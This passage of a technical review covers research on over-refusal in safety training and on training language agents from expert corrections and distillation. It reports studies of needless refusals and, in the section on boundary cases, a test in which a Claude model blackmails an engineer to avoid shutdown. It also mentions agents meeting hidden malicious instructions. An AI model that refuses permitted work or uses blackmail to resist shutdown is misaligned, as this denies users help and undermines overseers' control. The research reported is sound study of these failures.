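| Harmless look-alikes (OR-Bench-Hard) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful prompts (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Harmful prompts (HEx-PHI) | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

The model trained with the matched prompts did far better on harmless requests than the model trained with Alpaca, using about a ninetieth as much data. However, it still refused many more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones than it had before training, and it complied with more harmful prompts than the Alpaca model did.

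It's surprising that a model would refuse school maths after training on 22,000 harmless instructions, since ordinary performance hardly changed when Bianchi and colleagues mixed safety examples with general instructions. The refusals probably had much more influence in Xue and colleagues' training, so Alpaca might do better in a mixture where refusals have less influence.

Another of their experiments is more convincing because it varies only how closely the harmless prompts match the harmful ones. Training on looser rewrites of the triggers raised refusals on Koala from 21.1% to 54.6%, and the loosest rewrites raised them to 60.3%, about as bad as with Alpaca. Compliance with harmful prompts on SORRY-Bench fell from 8.0% to 3.5% and 4.2%, respectively. So the content of the harmless data can matter a lot, and fixing its share of each batch, as some robot developers do, wouldn't be enough.

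Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", a crude method. By their count, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 4.9% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts before any further training. In the GOAL experiments, where GPT-5.1 was the judge, the same model refused 73.5%. The figures from Xue and colleagues are therefore useful for comparing training sets within their study, but not for estimating how often a model refuses.

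### Pairs of prompts on either side of the boundary

López-Ávila and colleagues create examples of requests a model should refuse alongside examples of requests it should answer. They observe that the right boundary between the two depends on where the model will be used. A civics tutor, for example, might need to refuse requests for propaganda about an election but answer factual questions about it, so a rule covering the whole topic would be wrong.

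For each harmful prompt in their training data, López-Ávila and colleagues use a program to write two new prompts on the same subject. One asks for something the model should refuse, such as persuasion or propaganda. The other asks for facts or an explanation. In one pair, the harmful prompt asks the model to argue that the Australian Border Force's enforcement of the country's 2020 refugee policy was malicious, and the harmless one asks what role the force played in that policy. Many people would consider the harmful prompt legitimate too. The researchers treat the boundary as a choice for whoever deploys the model, not as a fact about harm. The program makes 40% of the pairs clear-cut and 40% borderline, and the rest are mixed.

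Qwen3-8B writes its own replies. For harmful prompts it receives an extra instruction to refuse, which the training data leaves out, and training teaches it to copy the refusals. For harmless prompts, training penalises the difference between the new model and the original one:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta] = \sum_{v} p_0(v)\,\log\frac{p_0(v)}{p_\theta(v)},$$

where $p_0(v)$ is the probability that the original model gives to the next word $v$, and $p_\theta(v)$ is the new model's. The penalty is zero if the two models agree. The harmless examples therefore hold the model's behaviour in place, much as the robot's own actions do in IWR.

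To test the method, López-Ávila and colleagues made 1,539 further pairs from a separate set of prompts. The table shows the results of adding about 5,000 harmless prompts from pairs to the training data. The two Qwen rows come from different training mixtures, and R1-Distill is a second model of similar size.

| Model | Harmless half refused | Harmful half refused | XSTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|
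| Qwen3-8B, 4 passes through the data | 32.9% → 4.2% | 91.9% → 87.7% | – |
| Qwen3-8B, 12 passes | 53.0% → 4.6% | 90.6% → 87.8% | 13.2% → 13.2% |
| R1-Distill, 12 passes | 82.0% → 28.7% | 85.3% → 81.0% | 18.0% → 19.2% |

In the first comparison, the number of harmless prompts refused fell from 507 to 64, and the number of harmful prompts refused fell from 1,414 to 1,350. The model lost one needed refusal for about every seven needless ones it avoided. The test has equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, which real use probably doesn't. If only one in ten requests near the boundary were harmful, the model would avoid about 62 needless refusals for each needed one it lost. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how much damage a harmful answer does, so the judgment would be different for propaganda and for weapons.

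The loss of needed refusals is small but probably real, because the refusal rate on the harmful half fell in all three comparisons. A single fall of three or four points would be weak evidence, since changing the random seed alone moved the rate by up to about three points.

The pairs did not reduce refusals on XSTest (last column), although many of those refusals must have come from the same training. Refusals spread easily from political prompts to unrelated ones, both harmful and harmless, but the correction only affected prompts close to the political boundary. This fits the analysis behind GOAL, which found that the gradients of refusals were more similar to one another than the gradients of helpful replies were.

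### Other harmless data

General harmless prompts did help with XSTest in López-Ávila and colleagues' experiments, but how much they helped depended on which model had written the replies. The researchers added about 5,000 prompts from SafeChain, a public dataset. With the dataset's own replies, which another model had written, Qwen3-8B refused 15.2% of XSTest's harmless questions. With replies that Qwen3-8B had written itself and a second model had checked for refusals, it refused 5.2%. In a similar comparison with different refusal data, the rate fell from 25.2% to 4.4%.

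The model's replies to the general safety tests became slightly less safe in exchange. The experiment changed both the author of the replies and the checking, so it can't show which mattered. But the prompts were almost identical, so a developer whose harmless data isn't working should look at the replies before concluding that the prompts are too far from the boundary.

López-Ávila and colleagues also wrote 11,955 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, which they call FakeHarm. Adding them to the training data sharply reduced refusals on XSTest. However, many of FakeHarm's 18 prompt types, such as figures of speech, also appear in XSTest, so the improvement may come partly from training on prompts similar to those in the test. The paper is also inconsistent about whether unsafe replies increased. Compared with training on refusals alone, they fell according to the main text but rose according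 to a figure caption.

### Grading replies by rules

In all of these methods, the correct reply to a harmful prompt is still a refusal. Another approach is to grade the reply in more detail.

OpenAI tried this in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), which first describes a problem much like the one in Anthropic's early assistants. If the people who compare replies don't have precise instructions, their choices can make a model overcautious or judgmental. If the developer later wants different behaviour, people may have to label the data again.

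Mu and colleagues instead write rules for good and bad replies, such as that a refusal should not be judgmental. A language model checks each reply against the rules, and the result becomes part of the reward in reinforcement learning. The developer can change a rule without collecting thousands of new comparisons. This method reached an F1 score of 97.1, compared with 91.7 for training on human feedback.

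The F1 score here is the harmonic mean of the safety and usefulness scores, so it doesn't show which of the two improved. A model that scored 100% on one and 84.7% on the other would get 91.7, and so would a model that scored 91.7% on both.

Changing the reward doesn't remove the need for suitable prompts. Xue and colleagues also trained their Llama 3 model by reinforcement learning, using a rule that checked replies for harm. With Alpaca as the harmless data, the model refused none of the school maths problems and 6.7% of the Koala prompts, compared with 95.8% and 57.2% when it had learned by copying refusals. But it still refused 98.5% of the near-boundary prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, almost as many as before. Matched prompts lowered that to 57.1%, but the model then complied with 25.3% of the harmful prompts in SORRY-Bench, up from 8.2% with Alpaca.

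### Safe completions

A yes-or-no decision about whether to answer works badly for *dual-use* requests, which have both legitimate and harmful purposes. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the wiring and battery needed to ignite a firework material from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which had learned when to refuse, fully answered a neutrally worded version but refused outright when the same question sounded slightly more suspicious. The model was judging the user's intent from the wording, although the danger lay in the details of the answer.

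Yuan and colleagues' method, *safe completion*, trains the model to give the most helpful reply that the safety rules allow. OpenAI used it for GPT-5. In the first stage, the model learns from examples to choose between three kinds of reply. It answers harmless questions fully, gives only general information when the details would be dangerous, and otherwise refuses with a short reason and some alternatives. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards each reply with

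$$r = h \cdot s.$$

Here $s$ is a safety score and $h$ is a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. A reply can get a high $h$ by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and suggesting a useful alternative.

The table shows how this might work for a dual-use question, with invented scores.

| Reply | $s$ | $h$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
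| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| General overview | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

A bare refusal receives almost no reward, which removes the incentive that made Anthropic's early assistants evasive. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as being helpful while strictly following the safety rules, but as the last row shows, multiplying the scores lets a little extra helpfulness offset a mild violation. How often this happens would depend on how much the safety score drops for small violations.

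OpenAI also had to change its rules on wrongdoing. Under the earlier rules, the model had to refuse a prompt that asked for advice or instructions. The test is now whether the reply would make harm materially easier. The model can therefore answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. If the user states an intention to cause harm, the model should still refuse, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

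Yuan and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in a pair of otherwise identical models, and also compared o3 with GPT-5. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and graded four replies to each. In the controlled pair, safe completion made replies to dual-use prompts safer, while safety on clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts stayed about the same. The remaining violations were less serious, and the replies were substantially more helpful overall.

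However, the helpfulness score counted only replies that graders judged safe. If a refusal-trained model fully answers a risky question, the average excludes that helpful but unsafe reply and still includes the model's bare refusals. This could explain part of the difference in helpfulness. The prompts were also all related to safety, so the comparison doesn't cover the ordinary requests that make up most of a model's work.

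Safe completion also doesn't necessarily mean fewer refusals. In the firework example, GPT-5 declined to give the figures that o3 had given, and pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data instead. For a licensed professional, that's a new refusal, though more useful than "I can't help with that." The main benefit may be that each wrong decision hurts the user less. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims only for that benefit, and tries to make refusals more explanatory and constructive without changing which requests are refused.

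### Does training on boundary cases teach the general behaviour?

Training on paired prompts fixed the model's behavior at the boundary the prompts came from but didn't change its XSTest results. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic report that the same thing can happen when developers train a model directly against a failure they have found. Their experiments test whether a model learns a general lesson from difficult cases, though they concern misconduct rather than refusals.

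The failure appeared in fictional dilemmas where the model has a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over three dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues used Claude to generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. Training on these transcripts reduced the misbehaviour rate only to 15%.

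They got better results with transcripts in which the model also explained its ethical reasoning. To produce these, they generated the replies with added instructions about values such as honesty, then removed the instructions before training. They also tried a quite different dataset, in which a person faces a dilemma and the model gives advice.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
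|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data matched the best result with about 1/28 as much text, although it never put the model itself in a dilemma. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did better than those trained on dilemmas on an older version of these audits.

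Anthropic saw the same pattern in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the artificial dilemmas, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations unlike them, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments. Kutasov and colleagues point out that training on test-like cases also makes the remaining problem harder to detect, because the test no longer shows it.

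The replies, not just the choice of prompts, made a large difference to the success of the advice data, as they did with López-Ávila and colleagues' harmless data. As the last step in making the advice data, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the model misbehaved in 19% of runs, barely less than with no extra training. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the prompts raised the rate only to 2%.

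Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well. In one experiment, a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement from the constitution documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning in a separate test. Li, Wichers and colleagues found in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) that such documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. Two models with identical alignment training learned different values, depending on which statement of principles their earlier training documents described.

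Developers may be able to reduce over-refusal by explaining the reasons for refusing instead of collecting more look-alikes, but these experiments didn't measure needless refusals. A model that refused every task would also have a low blackmail score in the dilemmas, so a low score doesn't show that the model is still useful. Testing the idea would require training one model on paired prompts and another on the reasons behind the boundary, then comparing their refusals on a topic that neither was trained on.

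Training against known failures can also improve behaviour beyond the cases used to develop it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten failures, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents tuned each method on several safety benchmarks at once while trying to preserve general ability. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This may be because a method has to be fairly general to do well on several benchmarks at once. However, public benchmarks already measured these failures well, so the results may not extend to problems that nobody has characterised yet.

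Anthropic's more recent experience is less encouraging. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team gave this as its reason for its choice of research, not as an experimental result. But it came seven months after Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* and concerns the kind of training that had looked most promising there.

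## What changes when a language model acts over many steps?

A chatbot that answers a single question doesn't compound its errors as a robot does, because the user chooses the prompt. Too many refusals in its training data shift the boundary between answering and refusing, and the harm depends on how many requests it then wrongly refuses.

Even a single reply involves many steps, because a model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the earlier ones. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) points out that a model trained on another model's text has to continue its own text when it is used. This is a small-scale version of the covariate shift in behaviour cloning. One early mistake can spoil a long calculation, though in a single exchange the damage ends with the reply.

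Robot corrections also show engineers roughly how often a robot gets into trouble, such as when 20 of its 100 episodes need help. Red-team data lacks this information. If 20 of 100 attacks succeed, developers know how well the attackers did, but not how often ordinary users receive harmful replies.

The corrections also differ in kind. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, distinguishes interventions that withdraw the robot from danger from those that show how to recover and finish the task. A language model's refusal is like a withdrawal because it prevents harm but contains no example of useful work.

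### What protects a model's ordinary behaviour?

Language models start with broad abilities from pretraining, while many of the robot policies discussed earlier learned from a few hundred demonstrations. Developers can also penalise a model for drifting from its earlier version $\pi_0$ during reinforcement learning:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|x)]\Big].$$

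Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty measures drift only on training prompts, so if those are all red-team prompts, nothing directly restrains the model's replies to ordinary ones. RIFT uses the same kind of penalty for robots.

Pretraining doesn't guarantee protection either. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a company's internal documents, and the model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 85% to 45%. When ordinary chat made up 30% of the training data, the score fell only to 79%, but no mixture fully preserved the original score. The documents weren't refusals, so the size of the loss may not carry over to safety training.

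### Agents create their own later states

An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop. It takes an action, such as a command or a mouse click, receives the result, and chooses its next action. Its state is the whole history of the task so far, plus whatever it has changed on the computer.

Small error rates matter much more when a model acts over many steps. If a model needlessly refuses 2% of harmless requests, a user with one harmless question gets an answer 98% of the time. But if an agent needs 50 steps and has an independent 2% chance of stopping needlessly at each, it finishes only about 36% of its tasks.

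In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how far two programming agents drifted from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the expert they had learned to copy, by comparing their histories on ten problems. The distance fell slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then rose more slowly. Some of the distance could reflect a different but sound approach to the problem, but the pattern is what one would expect from compounding errors.

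Late takeovers are also likely to be a problem. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 619 failed runs by agents that operate a desktop computer. The median delay between an error and the first clear sign of it was 17 steps. In one run, the agent opened the wrong calendar application and created five events there. Each click worked, so an overseer waiting for a visible failure would have had no reason to step in.

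### On-policy expert corrections

Lauffer and colleagues' remedy is to let the learner begin a task and have an expert model finish it. They call the resulting data *on-policy expert corrections*, where "on-policy" means that the learner itself produced the states. They collect each run as follows:

1. They pick a turn between 0 and 30 at random.
2. The learner works on a software bug until that turn. If it finishes first, they discard the run.
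3. The expert takes over and works to the end. It receives the full history, but no warning that another model produced it.
4. They keep the run only if the repaired program passes its tests. They also remove runs with signs of a loop, such as the same action three times in a row.
5. They train the learner on the expert's turns only.

Despite the name, the expert takes over at random, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The random gate therefore samples ordinary states as well as troubled ones, which avoids most of the skew in HG-DAgger's data. The expert then finishes the task, which adds more routine steps. If anything, the selection in step 4 favours milder failures, because it removes runs that the expert couldn't rescue.

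The table shows results for a learner with 32 billion parameters on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The learner had already trained on 2,000 full expert runs.

| Further training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 full expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0% |
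| The same, including the learner's own turns | 31.8% |
| The same, without the filter for loops | 36.4% |

The model trained on the even mixture solved 15 more problems than the one trained on the 3,000 expert runs, with about a third less data. That gap could be due to chance, but corrected runs also worked better than full expert runs for training a 7-billion-parameter model. In early tests, a mixture of the two worked better than either alone, as in much of the robot research.

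Lauffer and colleagues also report that later takeovers are more useful, but the differences they found are too small to conclude much from. Learners trained on takeovers at turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30 solved 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6% of the problems.

Including the learner's own turns wiped out almost the whole gain for the larger learner and made no difference for the smaller one. IWR, by contrast, improved when it kept the robot's actions. One likely reason is that the learner's turns include the mistakes the expert had to repair. Another is that language models choose their words at random from a distribution. If a robot always gives the same action in a state, training on that action changes nothing. For a language model, this is true only on average:

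$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big] = 0.$$

Any batch of replies differs from the average, so training on it changes the weights a little. Thinking Machines Lab found that fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on its own replies made it worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate.

### On-policy distillation

*On-policy distillation* avoids the gate altogether. The learner does the whole task, and a stronger model, the teacher, grades every token. If $y_t$ is the learner's token and $h_t$ is everything before it, the penalty is

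$$\log \pi_\theta(y_t|h_t) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t|h_t).$$

The penalty is about 2.3 if the learner gave the token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, and zero if the two probabilities are equal. Like DAgger, the method covers every state the learner visits, but the teacher only has to score the learner's choices, which takes much less computation than generating its own.

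The grades can also show where the original mistake occurred. In one example, a learner treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as only arithmetic and did not account for melting. The teacher penalised the words that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not the final wrong answer, which followed naturally from the earlier reasoning. A teacher that took over late would miss that first mistake.

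Distillation can also restore ordinary behaviour. Thinking Machines Lab trained the model whose instruction-following score had fallen to 79% on ordinary chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as its teacher. The score rose to 83%, and the model's score on questions about the company documents rose from 36% to 41%. The same approach might repair over-refusal if the earlier model answered the harmless requests well, but the experiment didn't test refusals.

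The method is already used at large scale. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with more than ten specialised teachers, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026).

Having a teacher grade a learner's attempts has weaknesses on long tasks. A poor learner may fail early, leaving the teacher to grade many more steps in an attempt that can no longer succeed. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with two methods in which the teacher controls a share of the turns that falls during training. In both, the teacher also supplies its own action for every turn, including those the learner controlled. The table shows the share of tasks solved, out of 466 taken from SWE-bench Verified.

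| Training | 4B learner | 8B learner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Full teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Teacher takes over partway | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Random choice of learner or teacher at each turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The best method beat distillation by 17 or 18 problems with each learner. Either gap alone could be luck, but the methods ranked in the same order for both learners. Distillation also needs the teacher's probabilities, which developers of closed models may not provide.

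A teacher can become less reliable in unfamiliar states as well. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) reports that the learner's text becomes steadily less likely under the teacher as a run goes on, and that longer training doesn't solve this. To address it, the method lets the teacher take some turns at first. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) selects which turns the teacher grades and how much to rely on each grade. *Teacher-Student Gaps Are Not Enough* (2026) gives a teacher's action more weight if the learner does better on the task after taking it, because a good action doesn't help a learner that can't follow it up. The last two methods bring back a kind of gate, but it depends on how useful the teacher's advice is rather than how close the learner is to failure.

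### Does training on failures harm routine work?

At least two 2026 studies train agents on data from failures and also test them on routine tasks. In both, routine performance improved.

Hu and colleagues built 8,577 training examples of recovery from real failures. They cut off each failed run at some point after the error and had the base model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, continue with a hint about what had gone wrong. If it kept failing, a stronger model tried. They kept a continuation only if it finished the task, then removed the hint and trained the base model on the result. For comparison, they trained another copy on an equal amount of text from successful runs of the same tasks. The table shows how often each version succeeded at least once in three attempts.

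| Training data | Starting after the base model's errors | Routine start, MyPCBench | Routine start, Odysseys |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 9.2% | 24.1% |
| Successful runs | 0.3% | 13.8% | 28.4% |
| Recoveries | 1.9% | 24.5% | 34.9% |

Training on recoveries improved performance on routine tasks more than training on successful runs did. The gap on MyPCBench, which supplied the building blocks for the training tasks, is about 20 tasks out of 184 and unlikely to be chance. The gap on Odysseys, a set of unrelated web tasks, is less certain.

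Xu and colleagues' robots, by contrast, got worse when trained on corrections alone. One likely reason for the difference is that each recovery in the language model's training data continues to the end of the task, so it includes plenty of routine work. The base model also wrote many of the recoveries, so they probably stayed close to its usual behaviour. Finally, the base model was weak to begin with, so it had little routine skill to lose.

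Every history in the recovery data contains an error, so the model could learn to flag errors in sound work. This possible side effect remains untested. Hu and colleagues found that the rate at which the model detected a problem rose from 19.9% to 35.2%, but every history in that test also contained an error.

Yin, Li and Wang (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, trained agents on repairs of their own safety failures, which included both harmful actions and needless refusals. The agent proposed eight repairs for each failure, and automatic checks scored them for safety, usefulness, needless refusal and valid tool use. Training used only repairs that met minimum standards on the last three and that no other repair beat overall.

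After two rounds, Qwen3-8B complied with 12.5% of harmful requests, down from 71.9%. Its success on harmless tasks rose from 74.2% to 83.6%, and its needless refusals fell from 10.4% to 8.2%. When Yin and colleagues chose repairs for safety alone, the agent completed only 28.6% of legitimate tasks in which it encountered hidden malicious instructions, compared with 39.2% for the full method. It was also no safer, complying with 14.1% of harmful requests.

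Training on written refusals alone is less predictable. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tests whether such training also stops models from using tools for harmful requests. In three of six models, harmful tool use fell by 20 to 62 percentage points, and those models kept at least 94.9% of their tool use on harmless requests. Two others stopped using tools for harmless requests, which a test using only harmful requests could have missed. The sixth got stuck repeating itself. Each model was trained only once, so it's unclear why the training worked for some models and not others.

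We found no study that trains a language agent on takeovers by real people and also measures how well it does routine work, though one may exist. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) uses human interventions to predict when people will step in. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) uses a rule-based overseer in place of a person and leaves real intervention logs for later work. It studies a routine fault. On 82–93% of unambiguous requests, the agents asked the user a question they could have answered themselves.
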